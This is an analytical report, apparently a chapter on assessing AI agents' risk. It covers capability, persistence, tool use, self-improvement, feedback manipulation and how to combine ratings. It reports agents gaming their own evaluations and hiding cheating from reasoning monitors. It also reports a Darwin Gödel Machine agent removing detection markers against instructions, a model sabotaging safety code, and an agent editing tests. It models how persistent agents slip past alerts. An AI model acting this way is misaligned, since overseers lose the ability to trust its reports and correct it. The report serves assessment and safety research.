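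The most direct check is to compare the score with the actual result. This works well for flight bookings but poorly for research, where checking a result may take as long as producing it. AISI considers successful cheating especially dangerous in such fields, and gives AI safety research as an example.

Assessors can also read a record of what the agent did, or have another model read it. In tests by Zhong and colleagues, AI monitors caught 86% to 89% of cheating on short puzzles but only 42% to 65% on larger software tasks. Asking the model about its own conduct is even less reliable. In AISI's tests, models described their cheating as wrong less than half the time. According to The Decoder, Opus 4.7 wrote no reasoning in 87% of the cases where it cheated, and GPT-5.6 Sol's reasoning gave no sign of a forbidden action in 40%.

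Using a check in training can make it less informative. Vaid describes an experiment by Baker and colleagues in which a monitor could detect reward hacking by reading a model's reasoning. When the researchers made the monitor's verdict part of the training reward, heavily trained models continued to cheat but stopped revealing it in their reasoning. Anthropic found that Mythos 5.1 was among the best models it had tested at controlling what appears in their reasoning, and takes this as weak evidence that the model may be harder to monitor. Assessors should therefore find out which checks the developer used in training, and give more weight to checks it did not use.

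## Assessing self-improvement

Ratings for capability, persistence, access and feedback manipulation describe a system as it was when tested. Self-improvement can make these ratings out of date if the system later changes or helps build a successor that nobody has tested. The term covers three processes, which leave different evidence and run at different speeds.

| Process | What changes | How an assessor can detect it | How fast it can act |
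|---|---|---|---|
| Learning in use | The agent's notes, prompts or tools | Compare the stored files before and after each job | Minutes |
| Self-modification | The program that runs the model, or the model's weights | Keep a fingerprint of the code and weights (a short value that changes if the files do) and check it regularly | Hours to weeks |
| Research automation | The next model | Examine the developer's records of who did the work, and whether its models are improving faster | Months |

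One agent can take part in all three. A coding agent at an AI company might save a note about a failed job, edit its own harness, and then write training code for the company's next model. An assessor who checked only the agent's weights would find no change at any point.

### An agent that rewrites its own code

The computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed the Gödel machine, a program that would rewrite its own code only after proving that the change would help. Such proofs are impossible in practice for modern AI systems, so Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, replaced the proof with a test. Their system starts from a single coding agent, which consists of Claude 3.5 Sonnet and a short program that lets the model run commands and edit files. The model stays the same throughout, and only the program around it changes. Each round has four steps:

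1. The system picks a parent from an archive of earlier agents.
2. A separate model, OpenAI's o1, reads the logs of the parent's failures and proposes one improvement.
3. The parent writes that improvement into a copy of its own code, which creates a new agent.
4. The new agent attempts a set of programming tasks. If it can still edit code, it joins the archive with its score. Otherwise the system discards it.

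An agent's chance of becoming a parent is proportional to

1 / (1 + e^(−10(α − 0.5))) × 1 / (1 + n)

where α is the share of tasks it solved and n is the number of working offspring it already has. The first factor favours high scorers, and the second favours agents that the search has neglected. An agent that solves half the tasks but has nine working offspring gets a weight of 0.05, about the same as an agent that solves a fifth of the tasks and has none. Weak agents therefore keep some chance of selection. This turned out to be useful, because the best final agent descended from two versions that had scored worse than their own parents.

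After 80 rounds, the best agent solved 50% of the tasks on SWE-bench, a test of repairing real software, up from 20% for the original agent. The run took about two weeks and cost about $22,000. A separate run on Polyglot, a test in several programming languages, raised the score from 14.2% to 30.7%. The improvements included more precise editing tools and a routine for making several attempts and choosing the best. The model stayed the same, so a SWE-bench assessment of the original agent would have understated the best agent's score by 30 percentage points two weeks later.

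Much of that gain did not depend on self-improvement. When the original agent made every modification, the best SWE-bench score still reached 39%, so letting the improved agents make the modifications added about 11 points. Some of those points may reflect extra spending, because the comparison run cost less than half as much. The archive mattered more, since the score reached only 23% when the system kept just its latest working version.

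The improvements carried over unevenly to other models. The program that evolved on SWE-bench raised Claude 3.7 Sonnet's score on that benchmark from 19% to 59.5%, but the one that evolved on Polyglot raised two other models' scores by only about one point. An assessor therefore has to repeat the tests when either the model or the program around it changes.

In a further experiment, the system gamed its own evaluation. Claude sometimes wrote that it had run a test when it had not, and Zhang and colleagues scored each new agent on how well it prevented this. Their detector relied on markers that the agent's code placed in the logs. After two modifications, one agent got a perfect score of 2 without solving the problem. It had removed the markers, despite an instruction to leave them alone. The best agent that made an honest attempt scored 1.67. The researchers had hidden the detector's code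 from the agents, and they saw more gaming when they left it visible. They found none in the main experiments, where they inspected logs and code changes by hand.

The Darwin Gödel Machine could not change its rules for choosing parents or maintaining its archive. *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026) describes two systems without that limit, Hyperagents and Gödel Agent, which can edit the procedure they use to modify themselves. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes Live-SWE-Agent, which rewrites its own tools while working on a task. Because nobody can approve each version of such an agent in advance, the operator needs an automatic record of every change, stored where the agent cannot edit it.

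### Losing safeguards through experience

An agent can also become less safe as it gets better at its work. Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) call this misevolution in *Your Agent May Misevolve*. They had a coding agent, built on the open model Qwen3-Coder-480B, do three rounds of software repairs and write down the strategies it used. The agent refused 99.4% of requests for harmful code before this but only 54.4% with these notes, even though the model's weights had not changed. The share of harmful requests that succeeded rose from 0.6% to 20.6%.

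An automatic search for the best arrangement of coding steps had a similar effect, cutting another agent's refusals from 36.3% to 5.6%. The arrangement it found made three attempts at each task and combined them into one answer. Although this looked harmless, when the request was harmful the combining step could favour the most detailed attempt, which was also the most dangerous.

Models that trained on tasks they had generated themselves lost safety too, even when those tasks contained nothing harmful. This decline was gradual, whereas memory could change an agent's behaviour suddenly. In a simulated customer-service job, an agent's behaviour stayed stable for 50 rounds, until it granted an unreasonable refund and received a high rating. By round 60 its unsafe behaviour had jumped, because it had learned to associate refunds with high ratings. A monthly safety test would catch the gradual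 decline but might detect a sudden one weeks too late, so an agent with a memory also needs a short test after every batch of new entries.

Some of the study's other results are weaker evidence about self-improvement. Agents created or reused tools unsafely in 65.5% of cases on average, but the study does not compare this with how they handled the same tasks before they had built any tools. In another test, several leading models in more than 60% of cases took actions that had received good ratings in the past but harmed the user or the business. None did so without a memory. The researchers wrote those memories by hand, so the test shows that misleading experience can corrupt an agent, but not how often ordinary experience does.

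Simple remedies helped only partly. Telling the coding agent to treat its memories as references, not rules, raised its refusal rate from 54.4% to 66.9%. Deleting the notes should restore the original behaviour, since the weights are the same. But an operator needs a saved copy to undo a change to the weights. The models in the study date from 2025 or earlier, so the exact rates may not apply to current ones. Evaluators can easily reuse the study's design by running the same safety test on a new agent and on one that has been at work for a month.

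### How much of its own development AI does

Anthropic has published figures on how much of its own development Claude has taken over. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged in May 2026, up from a low single-digit percentage before February 2025. It also reports that the typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. According to a securities filing that Infobae reported in October 2026, Claude's share had passed 90% by September, and code per engineer in the third quarter was more than 45 times the 2024 level.

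In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic also estimated that Claude led 26% of its AI research and development in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. Campbell (2026) reported the estimate under the headline *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*. Some caution is sensible because the estimate relies on ratings by Anthropic's own models.

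The amount of code produced is a poor measure of research speed. Anthropic calls the eightfold figure "almost certainly an overstatement of the true productivity gain". Suppose a project takes 16 hours, half of them spent writing code. If coding becomes eight times as fast, the project takes nine hours, which is only about 1.8 times as fast. Even if coding took no time at all, the project would be only twice as fast.

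The share of work that Claude led also doesn't show who chose the questions. In *When AI builds itself*, Anthropic reports that Claude is much better at running experiments than at deciding which ones are worth running. When the company asked its models to speed up the code that trains a small AI model, Claude Mythos Preview made it 52 times as fast. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it four times as fast. In a research project on whether a weaker model can supervise a stronger one, Claude agents recovered 97% of a performance gap, while two researchers recovered 23% in about a week. But people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules, and the result did not transfer cleanly to full-scale models.

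Anthropic also tested research judgement. It collected 129 moments when a researcher had taken a detour, and asked Claude what it would have done next. A second Claude model, given the outcome of each session, rated Mythos Preview's suggestion above the researcher's 64% of the time. For the best model of November 2025, the figure was 51%. Anthropic deliberately picked moments when the researchers' choices had gone badly, so the 64% does not mean that Claude has better judgement than they do, but the improvement between models is still informative.

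Asking staff how much faster they work is not much better. In a March 2026 poll of 130 Anthropic researchers, the median answer was that Mythos Preview let them produce about four times as much as they could without AI. Anthropic thinks the real gain was somewhat lower. METR (2026) reviewed an earlier staff survey that Anthropic had used in a risk report and found that the results provided little evidence about risk, partly because the sample was small and people answer such questions unreliably.

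The best evidence comes from how fast the models improve. *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) summarises what METR staff found during 11 weeks at Anthropic between August and October 2026. Since October 2025, the scores of Anthropic's models on well-specified tasks had risen 1.9 times as fast as in the preceding 19 months (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other analyses of the data gave ratios from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models gave 1.4. METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the increase in pace.

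Outsiders cannot check most of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative. But Anthropic's own estimate was similar. Its public risk report in August stated that AI had sped up its research considerably but had not yet doubled the pace, while a private version put the central estimate just below a twofold speedup, according to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026). An assessor should rate research automation on the twofold change in progress rather than the 45-fold change in code, because the change in progress is relevant, though uncertain.

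### When faster research speeds up research

If AI did all the research, the pace of AI progress could double once or, much more worryingly, keep rising. Which happens depends on a quantity researchers call r, the number of times software efficiency doubles for each doubling of cumulative research effort. Software efficiency is how much AI work a given set of chips can do, so doubling it lets the same chips run twice as many AI researchers.

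Finding new improvements gets harder as research goes on. To double efficiency, total effort so far has to grow by a factor of 2^(1/r), so each doubling takes that many times as much work as the one before. But twice as many AI researchers are available to do the work. With a fixed number of chips, this gives

time for the next doubling = time for the last doubling × 2^(1/r) / 2

Suppose the first doubling takes 12 months. If r is 2, each doubling needs 1.41 times as much work as the last but has twice the workforce, so it takes 0.71 times as long, and the second doubling takes about 8.5 months. If r is 0.5, each doubling needs four times as much work and takes twice as long, so the second takes 24 months.

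| r | First doubling | Second | Third | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 12 months | 8.5 | 6 | 4.2 |
| 1.2 | 12 months | 10.7 | 9.5 | 8.5 |
| 1 | 12 months | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| 0.5 | 12 months | 24 | 48 | 96 |

Progress speeds up when r is above 1 and slows down when it is below 1. Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?* uses Ajeya Cotra's terms "foom" and "fizzle" for these cases. The model sets no upper limit on progress, so with r at 2 it predicts infinitely many doublings within three and a half years. Real software must eventually approach some limit, and r would presumably fall as it did.

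The evidence does not settle whether the true value is above or below 1. *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be*, an analysis by the research organisation Forethought, uses a range of 0.4 to 3.6 with a median of 1.2, and gives about a 60% chance that progress would accelerate after full automation. *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* presents estimates for computer vision, reinforcement learning and language models, with ranges that straddle 1. According to the post, researchers measure both the effort and the resulting progress very imperfectly.

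The model may also be wrong about where the measured progress came from. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* suggests that much of it came from better data, and from a few changes that help more as developers use more computing power. With a fixed number of chips, gains that depend on larger training runs would stop, and estimates of r based on past progress would be too high. But Epoch AI also thinks some earlier analyses used overly conservative estimates, so correcting both errors might not lower the figures overall.

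An r just above 1 would not produce an explosion by itself. At Forethought's median of 1.2, the time per doubling falls only from 12 months to 8.5 by the fourth doubling. Most of the early change in Forethought's forecast comes from AI taking over the research, which Forethought expects to make software progress about eight times as fast as in 2020–2024, with a range of 2 to 32. That jump does not depend on r, so an assessor has reason to expect a sudden speed-up even if progress then slows down.

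The main objection is that research needs computing power as well as researchers. AI companies learn by running experiments, and a laboratory with a thousand times as many AI researchers but the same chips might not be able to run many more of them. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) sets out two necessary conditions for runaway progress. Researchers must be able to substitute readily for computing power, for example by choosing experiments more carefully, and AI must improve itself faster than new ideas become harder to find. The paper's baseline estimate suggests that such substitution is possible. But when the paper accounts for the growing size of experiments on frontier models, it finds that extra researchers are of little use without extra chips.

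Estimates of how much progress speeds up when labour becomes faster differ widely for the same reason. Anthropic estimated that doubling the overall pace of progress would require a gain in staff productivity roughly ten times as large as the one it had observed. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* disputes this and guesses that making researchers five times as fast would be enough. METR later found that the pace had roughly doubled, which fits the lower figure better, though nobody has measured the productivity gain well. METR also found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year, as Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*. Computing power may still limit the process later, when AI does nearly all the work and only chips are in short supply.

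### An expiry date for the other ratings

The entry for self-improvement should state, for each of the three processes, what the system can change, who approves the change, and how much of the work the system does. It should also say when the other ratings stop being valid.

For learning in use, the ratings should expire after a set amount of experience, such as a number of new memory entries or the first tool the agent builds for itself. For self-modification, they should apply to one version of the code and weights, and expire when the fingerprint changes. For research automation, they should expire on a calendar date, because most operators will replace the model with its successor as soon as they can.

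An assessor can work out that date from the margin of safety. Suppose an operator's safeguards are adequate as long as the agent cannot complete attacks that would take an expert 40 hours, and the current model's time horizon on such work is ten hours. Two doublings would use up the margin. At METR's latest rate of one doubling every 3.6 months, that would take about seven months, or less than four if the pace doubled again. The expiry date should come well before then, because the rate is uncertain and repeating the tests takes time.

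An assessment of frontier models can already be months old when it is published. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the models it had on 15 July was low, but considered it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. METR published the review on 5 November, when the assessment was nearly four months old. Horizons had been doubling in slightly less time than that. Once an assessment's expiry date passes, operators should treat its ratings as missing until someone repeats the tests.

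## Combining the properties into one judgement

Even with up-to-date ratings for all five properties, someone has to judge how dangerous the system is overall. Any formula for combining the ratings relies on an assumption about how harm happens, and two reasonable formulas can rank the same systems in opposite orders.

### Four rules applied to two systems

Suppose an assessor rates two systems from 0 to 1 on each property. System A is very capable but does little on its own. System B is less capable, but it is persistent and has access to many tools.

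| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Capability | 0.9 | 0.6 |
| Persistence | 0.1 | 0.8 |
| Tool use | 0.1 | 0.8 |
| Self-improvement | 0 | 0.4 |
| Feedback manipulation | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| **Sum** | 1.3 | 3.2 |
| **Product** | 0 | 0.092 |
| **Minimum** | 0 | 0.4 |
| **Maximum** | 0.9 | 0.8 |

B comes out as more dangerous under the sum, the product and the minimum, but A does under the maximum.

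Adding the ratings treats the properties as interchangeable. An extra 0.1 of capability counts the same in a system with no tools as in one that runs a power grid, and a high rating on one property can make up for a low rating on another. Adding up rewards has caused a similar problem in training. The survey *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026) describes research on models that receive a reward for each step of their reasoning. Summing these rewards was a main cause of reward hacking, and using the lowest future reward instead reduced it substantially, presumably because several good-looking steps could no longer make up for a bad one.

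Multiplying the ratings means that a single zero makes the overall risk score zero, however high the other ratings are. System A scores zero only because it does not help to build other AI systems, but it might still help someone write malware.

Taking the minimum assumes that the lowest-scoring property limits the harm. Raising B's persistence from 0.8 to 1 would not change the combined score, because self-improvement would still be the lowest at 0.4.

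Taking the maximum assumes that any one property is dangerous enough by itself. The reversed ranking also depends on treating 0.9 for capability as more than 0.8 for persistence, although the two scales have no common unit.

The rules also give different estimates of how much a remedy would reduce risk. If the operator cut B's tool use from 0.8 to 0.1, the sum would fall by about a fifth and the product by seven eighths. The minimum would drop from 0.4 to 0.1, while the maximum would stay at 0.8 because B's persistence is also 0.8.

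### A formula with interaction terms

Sienicki and Sienicki propose a formula that allows properties to reinforce each other without making all of them necessary:

ρₖ = σ(b₀ + Σ bᵢzᵢ + Σ bᵢⱼzᵢzⱼ)

The first sum runs over the individual factors, and the second counts each pair of factors once.

- ρₖ is the score for one route to harm, labelled k.
- zᵢ is the system's rating on factor i, such as persistence.
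- b₀ sets the score when every rating is zero.
- bᵢ is the weight of factor i by itself. A negative weight means that the factor lowers the score.
- bᵢⱼ is the extra weight that factors i and j have in combination.
- σ(u) = 1/(1 + e^(−u)) converts any number into a score between 0 and 1. It gives 0.5 when u is zero.

In an example with invented numbers that shows the effect of the interaction term, persistence and tool use are the only factors, b₀ is −4, each factor has a weight of 1 and the pair has a weight of 6. A system with neither property scores 0.02. The score is 0.04 for a system rated 0.8 on only one property, and 0.81 for a system rated 0.8 on both. Without the interaction term, that last score would be 0.08.

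Two factors can have a positive pair weight and still not reinforce each other in the final score, because the score cannot go above 1. If b₀ were 2 instead of −4, a system with neither tool use nor persistence would already score 0.88. Adding tool use would then raise the score by 0.062 in a system without persistence and by 0.057 in one with it.

Sienicki and Sienicki state that neither the form of the equation nor its weights are calibrated, and that the score is not a probability. Calibrating the equation would be very hard. Their route for autonomous misalignment has seven factors: capability, autonomy, access, persistence, strategic competence, degree of misalignment and weakness of safeguards. For this route alone, an assessor would need 29 numbers, made up of a weight for each factor, a weight for each of the 21 pairs of factors, and the intercept b₀. There have been no catastrophes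 of this kind from which to estimate them.

Misuse needs a different function, which includes only capability, access, the severity of the misuse and the weakness of safeguards. The user supplies the goal and can supply the persistence. Organisational failure and competitive pressure have their own functions. Sienicki and Sienicki caution that a factor left out of one of these shorter functions may still matter, and that the routes can affect one another, as when competition weakens a company's safeguards.

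They object to multiplying all the properties together because different routes to harm need different properties. A zero for a property that a route does not need would wrongly rule out harm by that route. The logistic formula avoids these false zeros, but σ never reaches zero, so the formula cannot represent an outcome that really is impossible. The assessor has to justify that impossibility and record it separately.

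An assessor can still use the structure without any weights. Within one route to harm, the lowest-rated property that the route requires limits the risk, as under the minimum rule. To wipe a shared archive, for example, an agent needs permission to delete and enough skill to issue the command, but not the ability to improve itself. Across routes, a system is at least as dangerous as its worst route, which is closer to the maximum rule.

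### Perrow on accidents in complex systems

The idea that combinations can be worse than their parts is older than AI agents. In *Normal Accidents* (1984), the sociologist Charles Perrow explained certain industrial disasters by two system features. The first is complex interactions, where parts affect one another in ways that designers and operators did not foresee. The second is tight coupling, where one event leads to the next too quickly or directly for people to step in.

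A university is complex but loosely coupled, so people usually have time to notice a mistake. A dam is tightly coupled but fairly simple. A nuclear power station is both complex and tightly coupled, and Perrow argued that occasional serious accidents in such a system are "normal" because they follow from its design. At Three Mile Island in 1979, a valve stuck open, an indicator misled the operators, and they cut back the emergency cooling the reactor needed.

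An agent that works across many connected services has complex interactions in Perrow's sense, and one that acts continuously without approval is tightly coupled. Rating its tools and persistence separately could therefore miss the danger of combining them. Sienicki and Sienicki cite Perrow as a reason to look for interacting failures, but add that this kind of work does not validate their equation. The comparison is also limited because an agent might search for ways around its safeguards, which a power station does not do.

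### Persistence with tool use

Persistence gives a system more attempts, and tools allow each attempt to change something. Suppose each attempt has a probability p of finding a route that the operator overlooked. If attempts are independent, the chance of finding one in n attempts is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If p is 1%, the chance of at least one success is 1% for a single attempt and 63% for a hundred. If the system has no way to affect anything, p is zero and persistence adds nothing. Real attempts are not independent, so an agent that learns from its failures will do better than the formula predicts, and one that repeats the same mistake will do worse.

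The case for this interaction rests mostly on such reasoning. The SysAdmin study found more power-seeking in longer attempts, but its agents all had similar access to the computer. To test the interaction, researchers would have to vary the number of attempts and the level of access independently.

### Persistence with feedback manipulation

Several experiments suggest that longer work brings more cheating. SpecBench measures the gap between an agent's results on visible and hidden tests, and Zhao and colleagues found that this gap widened with the size of the project. The largest gap was 21 percentage points on tasks needing fewer than 10,000 lines of code, but 100 points on some tasks needing more than 25,000. Size explained only about a fifth of the variation, and larger projects are also harder. But giving agents more steps on the same project did not reliably close the gap, and in several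 set-ups it made the worst cases worse.

Whether a model remembers earlier tasks also matters. In *Hack-Verifiable Environments*, Roth, Samanta and colleagues (2026) planted ways to cheat in text-based games so that a program could detect each use. Three models played ten rounds of Wordle in a row while remembering earlier rounds. They often took several rounds to find a file containing the answer, but once they had used it, they almost always used it again. A one-round test would have missed much of this cheating.

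Roth and colleagues call the repeated cheating "addictive". A simpler explanation is that the model remembers where the answer is and can easily get it again. Researchers could distinguish between these explanations by erasing the model's memory after it first cheats.

Length may also matter for a reason unrelated to persistence. In *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, Thaman (2026) gave 13 models chains of up to seven linked tasks that could be solved honestly or through shortcuts. Cheating was rare in chains of one or two tasks and rose sharply at five. The agent could check its results on the first four tasks but not on the fifth, so the lack of feedback could explain the rise better than the length of the chain.

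### Tool use with feedback manipulation

The clearest experimental evidence concerns this pair, because researchers have changed what agents could access while keeping the models the same. Thaman compared an ordinary test environment with a hardened one, which had stricter checks, better protection for the grading files and less access to other files. The rate of cheating fell from 6.5% in the ordinary environment to 0.8% in the hardened one. The share of tasks completed fell from 83.2% to 82.8%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Restricting file access alone cut cheating by about 37%.

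How much hardening the environment helps depends on the model. Claude Opus 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 did not cheat on the standard tasks even in the ordinary environment, so hardening could not improve their record there. DeepSeek-R1-Zero cheated 13.9% of the time and had much more room to improve. The model and its access to a grader therefore interact in the strict sense, because the same access carried very different risks with different models.

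Zhong and colleagues also found that giving models a fuller set of tools increased cheating on software repairs. They suspect this is because developers mostly train the models in set-ups with tools. *Who Grades the Agent?* (2026) lists the ways an agent's work can affect its own score, such as using leaked answers or tampering with the checks, and reports that agents have already used all of them. None of the testing frameworks it compares fully prevents agents from misusing their access.

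### Self-improvement with feedback manipulation

When developers or agents search for a better version of a system, they usually keep the one with the best score. If a version can raise its score by cheating, they may keep it for that reason, and later versions may inherit the cheating.

Zhao and colleagues tested part of this process by comparing three ways of choosing which version of a program to develop further. With the coding agent Codex, always keeping the program with the best visible score produced the largest gap between visible and hidden test scores. With another agent, OpenCode, the same method did better than a branching search. The evidence that selection amplifies cheating is therefore mixed, and it comes from selecting among programs the agents wrote, not among the agents themselves.

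The Darwin Gödel Machine is a more direct example, since one of its agents got a perfect score by removing the markers that its evaluation relied on. Anthropic's November 2025 experiment showed a different danger, when a model that had learned to cheat went on to sabotage code for safety research. Such sabotage could weaken the safeguards on a later model. But nobody seems to have demonstrated the full cycle, in which a successor inherits a cheat and passes it on to its own successor.

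### When greater skill lowers the risk

Capability can make a system safer, especially over a long run. An agent with a 1% chance of a serious mistake at each step has a 63% chance of making at least one in 100 steps. If greater skill cuts the chance per step to 0.1%, the chance over 100 steps falls to about 10%. The same improvement would reduce the risk on a single step by less than one percentage point.

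That applies to accidents, but in misuse the agent's skill serves the attacker, and fewer mistakes mean a more effective attack. Capability would therefore need a negative weight for accidents and a positive weight for misuse, which is perhaps the strongest reason to give each route its own function.

| Capability combined with | How it can lower risk | How it can raise risk | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
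| Persistence | Fewer mistakes over a long run | More long tasks completed, including harmful ones | Experiments on task completion, few on harm |
| Tool use | Fewer accidental deletions and disclosures | More success in finding routes that the operator overlooked | Mostly individual incidents |
| Self-improvement | Better safety research and testing | Untested successors arrive sooner | Mostly developers' own measurements |
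| Feedback manipulation | More tasks completed without cheating | More ways to cheat successfully | Experiments with conflicting results |

The experiments on feedback manipulation conflict partly because they use different kinds of tasks. Zhong and colleagues generally found more cheating by more capable models, whereas Zhao and colleagues found smaller gaps for stronger models. Zhong and colleagues' tasks had no honest solution, so more skill could only help a model cheat. Every task in SpecBench has an honest solution, which stronger models find more often.

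Thaman made tasks harder to solve honestly without changing the opportunities to cheat. All 13 models cheated more on the harder versions. Even Opus 4.5 and Sonnet 4.5, which had not cheated on the standard tasks, cheated in 1.2% and 1.8% of cases, though either increase on its own could be due to chance. How often a model cheats therefore seems to depend on its skill relative to the task's difficulty.

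### Multiplying motive, capability and evasion

The most systematic attempt to combine such measurements appeared in November 2026. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural Framework for Predicting and Understanding Loss of Control*, drew on theories of human crime, in which harm requires motivation, ability and weak control. They score a model on three factors and multiply the results:

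score = M × C × E

M stands for misaligned motive, such as self-preservation, power-seeking and flattery. C is harm-enabling capability, including the ability to work autonomously and carry out cyberattacks. E is monitoring evasion, including deception, sabotage and awareness of being monitored. The three factors divide into 13 aspects, which the researchers measured with 29 tasks. They averaged the scores within each factor before multiplying the three together.

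They then tested whether the score predicted behaviour in 400 simulated cases based on 20 scenarios. A case counted as a failure only if the model carried out a specified harmful action and a monitor, GPT-4.1, did not catch it. Across 13 models, the correlation between the overall score and the average failure rate was 0.84, where 1 would be a perfect match. With only 13 models, the true correlation could plausibly be from about 0.5 to 0.95. For individual pairs of model and scenario, the correlation was 0.57, so the score accounted for only about a third of the variation among pairs.

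These results are encouraging for tests that need relatively few resources. They do not establish that multiplication is the right rule, because Huang and colleagues do not compare the product with a sum, a minimum or any other combination. Part of the result also follows from their definition of failure. A case counted only if the model both caused harm and evaded the monitor, so some ability to do each was necessary.

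The models were also too similar to show whether the factors should be added or multiplied. Their overall scores ran from 0.06 to 0.17, so a typical factor was between about 0.39 and 0.55. Sums and products usually rank systems similarly when no factor is close to zero. A better test would include systems with one very low factor, such as a capable model with harmful aims that is very poor at evading monitors. If such systems rarely failed, that would favour multiplication.

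The paper's work on reducing risk allows a rough comparison of the two rules, though that was not its purpose. Training one model, Qwen3.5-27B, to have fewer misaligned motives cut its failure rate from 0.32 to 0.25. Telling the monitor which kinds of evasion to expect from the original model cut the rate from 0.32 to 0.30. Using both should give a rate of about 0.23, whether the two effects add or each removes a fixed proportion of the failures. The actual rate was 0.22, which fits either rule.

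The framework is also limited in what it can show about the five properties because access is not one of its factors and some scenarios supplied the motive. The researchers gave the models whatever tools each scenario required. In one published example, the instructions told the model to keep a forbidden copy of a dangerous file, so the failure partly reflected obedience. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that multiplying the factors leaves their finer interactions unexplored.

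### Whether a capability score would be enough

Because the properties often rise together, an assessor might do better with one well-measured capability score than with five rough ratings. Huang and colleagues provide some support for this. They found that larger models tended to have higher risk scores, and that letting three Qwen models reason before answering increased their capabilities and raised their scores for misaligned motive by 18% to 33%.

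Models with nearly the same capability can behave very differently. In Thaman's tests, OpenAI's o3 completed 87.9% of the tasks and Claude Opus 4.5 completed 88.5%, but o3 cheated in 11.8% of cases and Opus 4.5 in none. Roth and colleagues found that GPT-5.4 and GPT-5-Codex each won about 52% of the games in which they did not cheat, but GPT-5.4 cheated in 8.5% of its sessions and GPT-5-Codex in 23.3%. Huang and colleagues report that Gemini 3 Pro failed more often than GPT-5.2 despite having similar capabilities, which they attribute to a difference in monitoring evasion.

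A correlation found across past deployments does not show how risky it would be to give the same model more access. When the properties tend to occur together, their interactions are also hard to detect. If every highly capable system in the data is also persistent and well connected, nobody can tell from that data whether the danger comes from capability alone or from the combination.

A capability score may be enough to forecast how risky AI in general will be in a few years. But if someone is choosing between o3 and Opus 4.5 for work that only an automatic test will check, the score would show only that the two are about equally good at the job.

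## Comparing a constrained capable system with a weaker persistent one

Choosing between two systems gets harder when the more capable one is also the more restricted one.

Suppose a company runs two AI systems, an answerer and an agent. The answerer outperforms human experts in chemistry, programming and strategy. It answers a typed question, and the software then erases the exchange. The answerer has no tools, memory or ongoing tasks. The agent is about as good as a junior programmer. It runs for days at a time, executes code and sends messages. It also keeps notes on what worked, rewrites its own scripts, and sometimes edits a test to make its work pass. The two resemble the systems that different formulas ranked in opposite orders.

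### How far persistence can make up for low capability

Suppose a plan from the answerer would break into a poorly protected server 20% of the time, while the agent has a 0.1% chance on each try. If the tries are independent, the number the agent needs to match the answerer is

n = ln(1 − 0.2) / ln(1 − 0.001) ≈ 223.03

so 224 tries are enough. At one try every ten minutes, that takes about a day and a half. An agent with a tenth of the chance per try would need about ten times as many tries, or a little over two weeks.

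Retries help even more on a task with many steps, because the agent can fix a mistake before it spoils later steps. A system that gets each step right 99% of the time, with one try per step, completes a 100-step task 37% of the time. A system that gets each step right 90% of the time would almost never finish with one try per step. But with up to three tries per step, it gets 99.9% of the steps right and completes the whole task 90% of the time. It needs only about 11 extra tries, since most steps succeed on the first try.

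These figures overstate the agent's chance of success because they treat its tries as independent. Suppose only one server in 100 has a weakness that the agent can find, and the agent finds it in one try out of ten. Its average chance on a single try is still 0.1%. But after 224 tries on the same server, its chance is only 1%, because the other 99 servers have no weakness it can find. If it tried 224 different servers once each, its chance of getting into at least one would be back to 20%. Persistence therefore helps most when an agent has many targets to choose from.

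Learning has the opposite effect. If each failure raised the agent's chance of success on the next try by 1% of its current value, the agent would need 118 tries instead of 224.

The agent must also recognise when a step has failed. If it notices 99% of its failures, its chance of completing the 100 steps falls from 90% to 81%. If it notices 90%, the chance is 31%, lower than the more reliable system's chance with no retries. If it notices half, the chance is below 1%. Feedback manipulation can therefore make an agent less effective, since an agent that edits a failing test removes the signal it needs to know that it should try again.

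Repeated tries also give the operator more chances to notice the agent. If each try has a 1% chance of triggering an alert, 224 tries all go unnoticed only about 11% of the time. If an alert stops the agent, its chance of succeeding first drops from 20% to about 8%, and even unlimited tries would raise it only to 9%. A single try based on the answerer's plan would go unnoticed 99% of the time. Monitoring therefore limits a persistent system much more than a capable one, if someone responds to the alerts.

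### Proposals for capable systems without agency

Researchers proposed building systems like the answerer long before modern language models. In 2012 Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, criticised the Singularity Institute (now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute) for neglecting what he called tool AI. *Holden Karnofsky’s Singularity Institute Objection 2* reproduces the argument, which uses Google Maps as its main example. The program scores possible routes and displays the best one, which the driver is free to ignore.

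According to Karnofsky, tools and agents both calculate which action would maximise some quantity, given the available data. A tool then displays that action, while an agent carries it out. Programmers who can separate the calculation from the execution can leave the execution out. *Tools versus agents* illustrates the benefit with a system that is asked to prevent human suffering and proposes two plans, killing everyone or curing all diseases. A person who sees both plans can reject the first.

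Karnofsky also replies to the objection that a system must become an agent to gather data or improve itself. A tool could recommend what data to collect and let people decide. Self-improvement could stop after a set number of rounds and produce a better tool.

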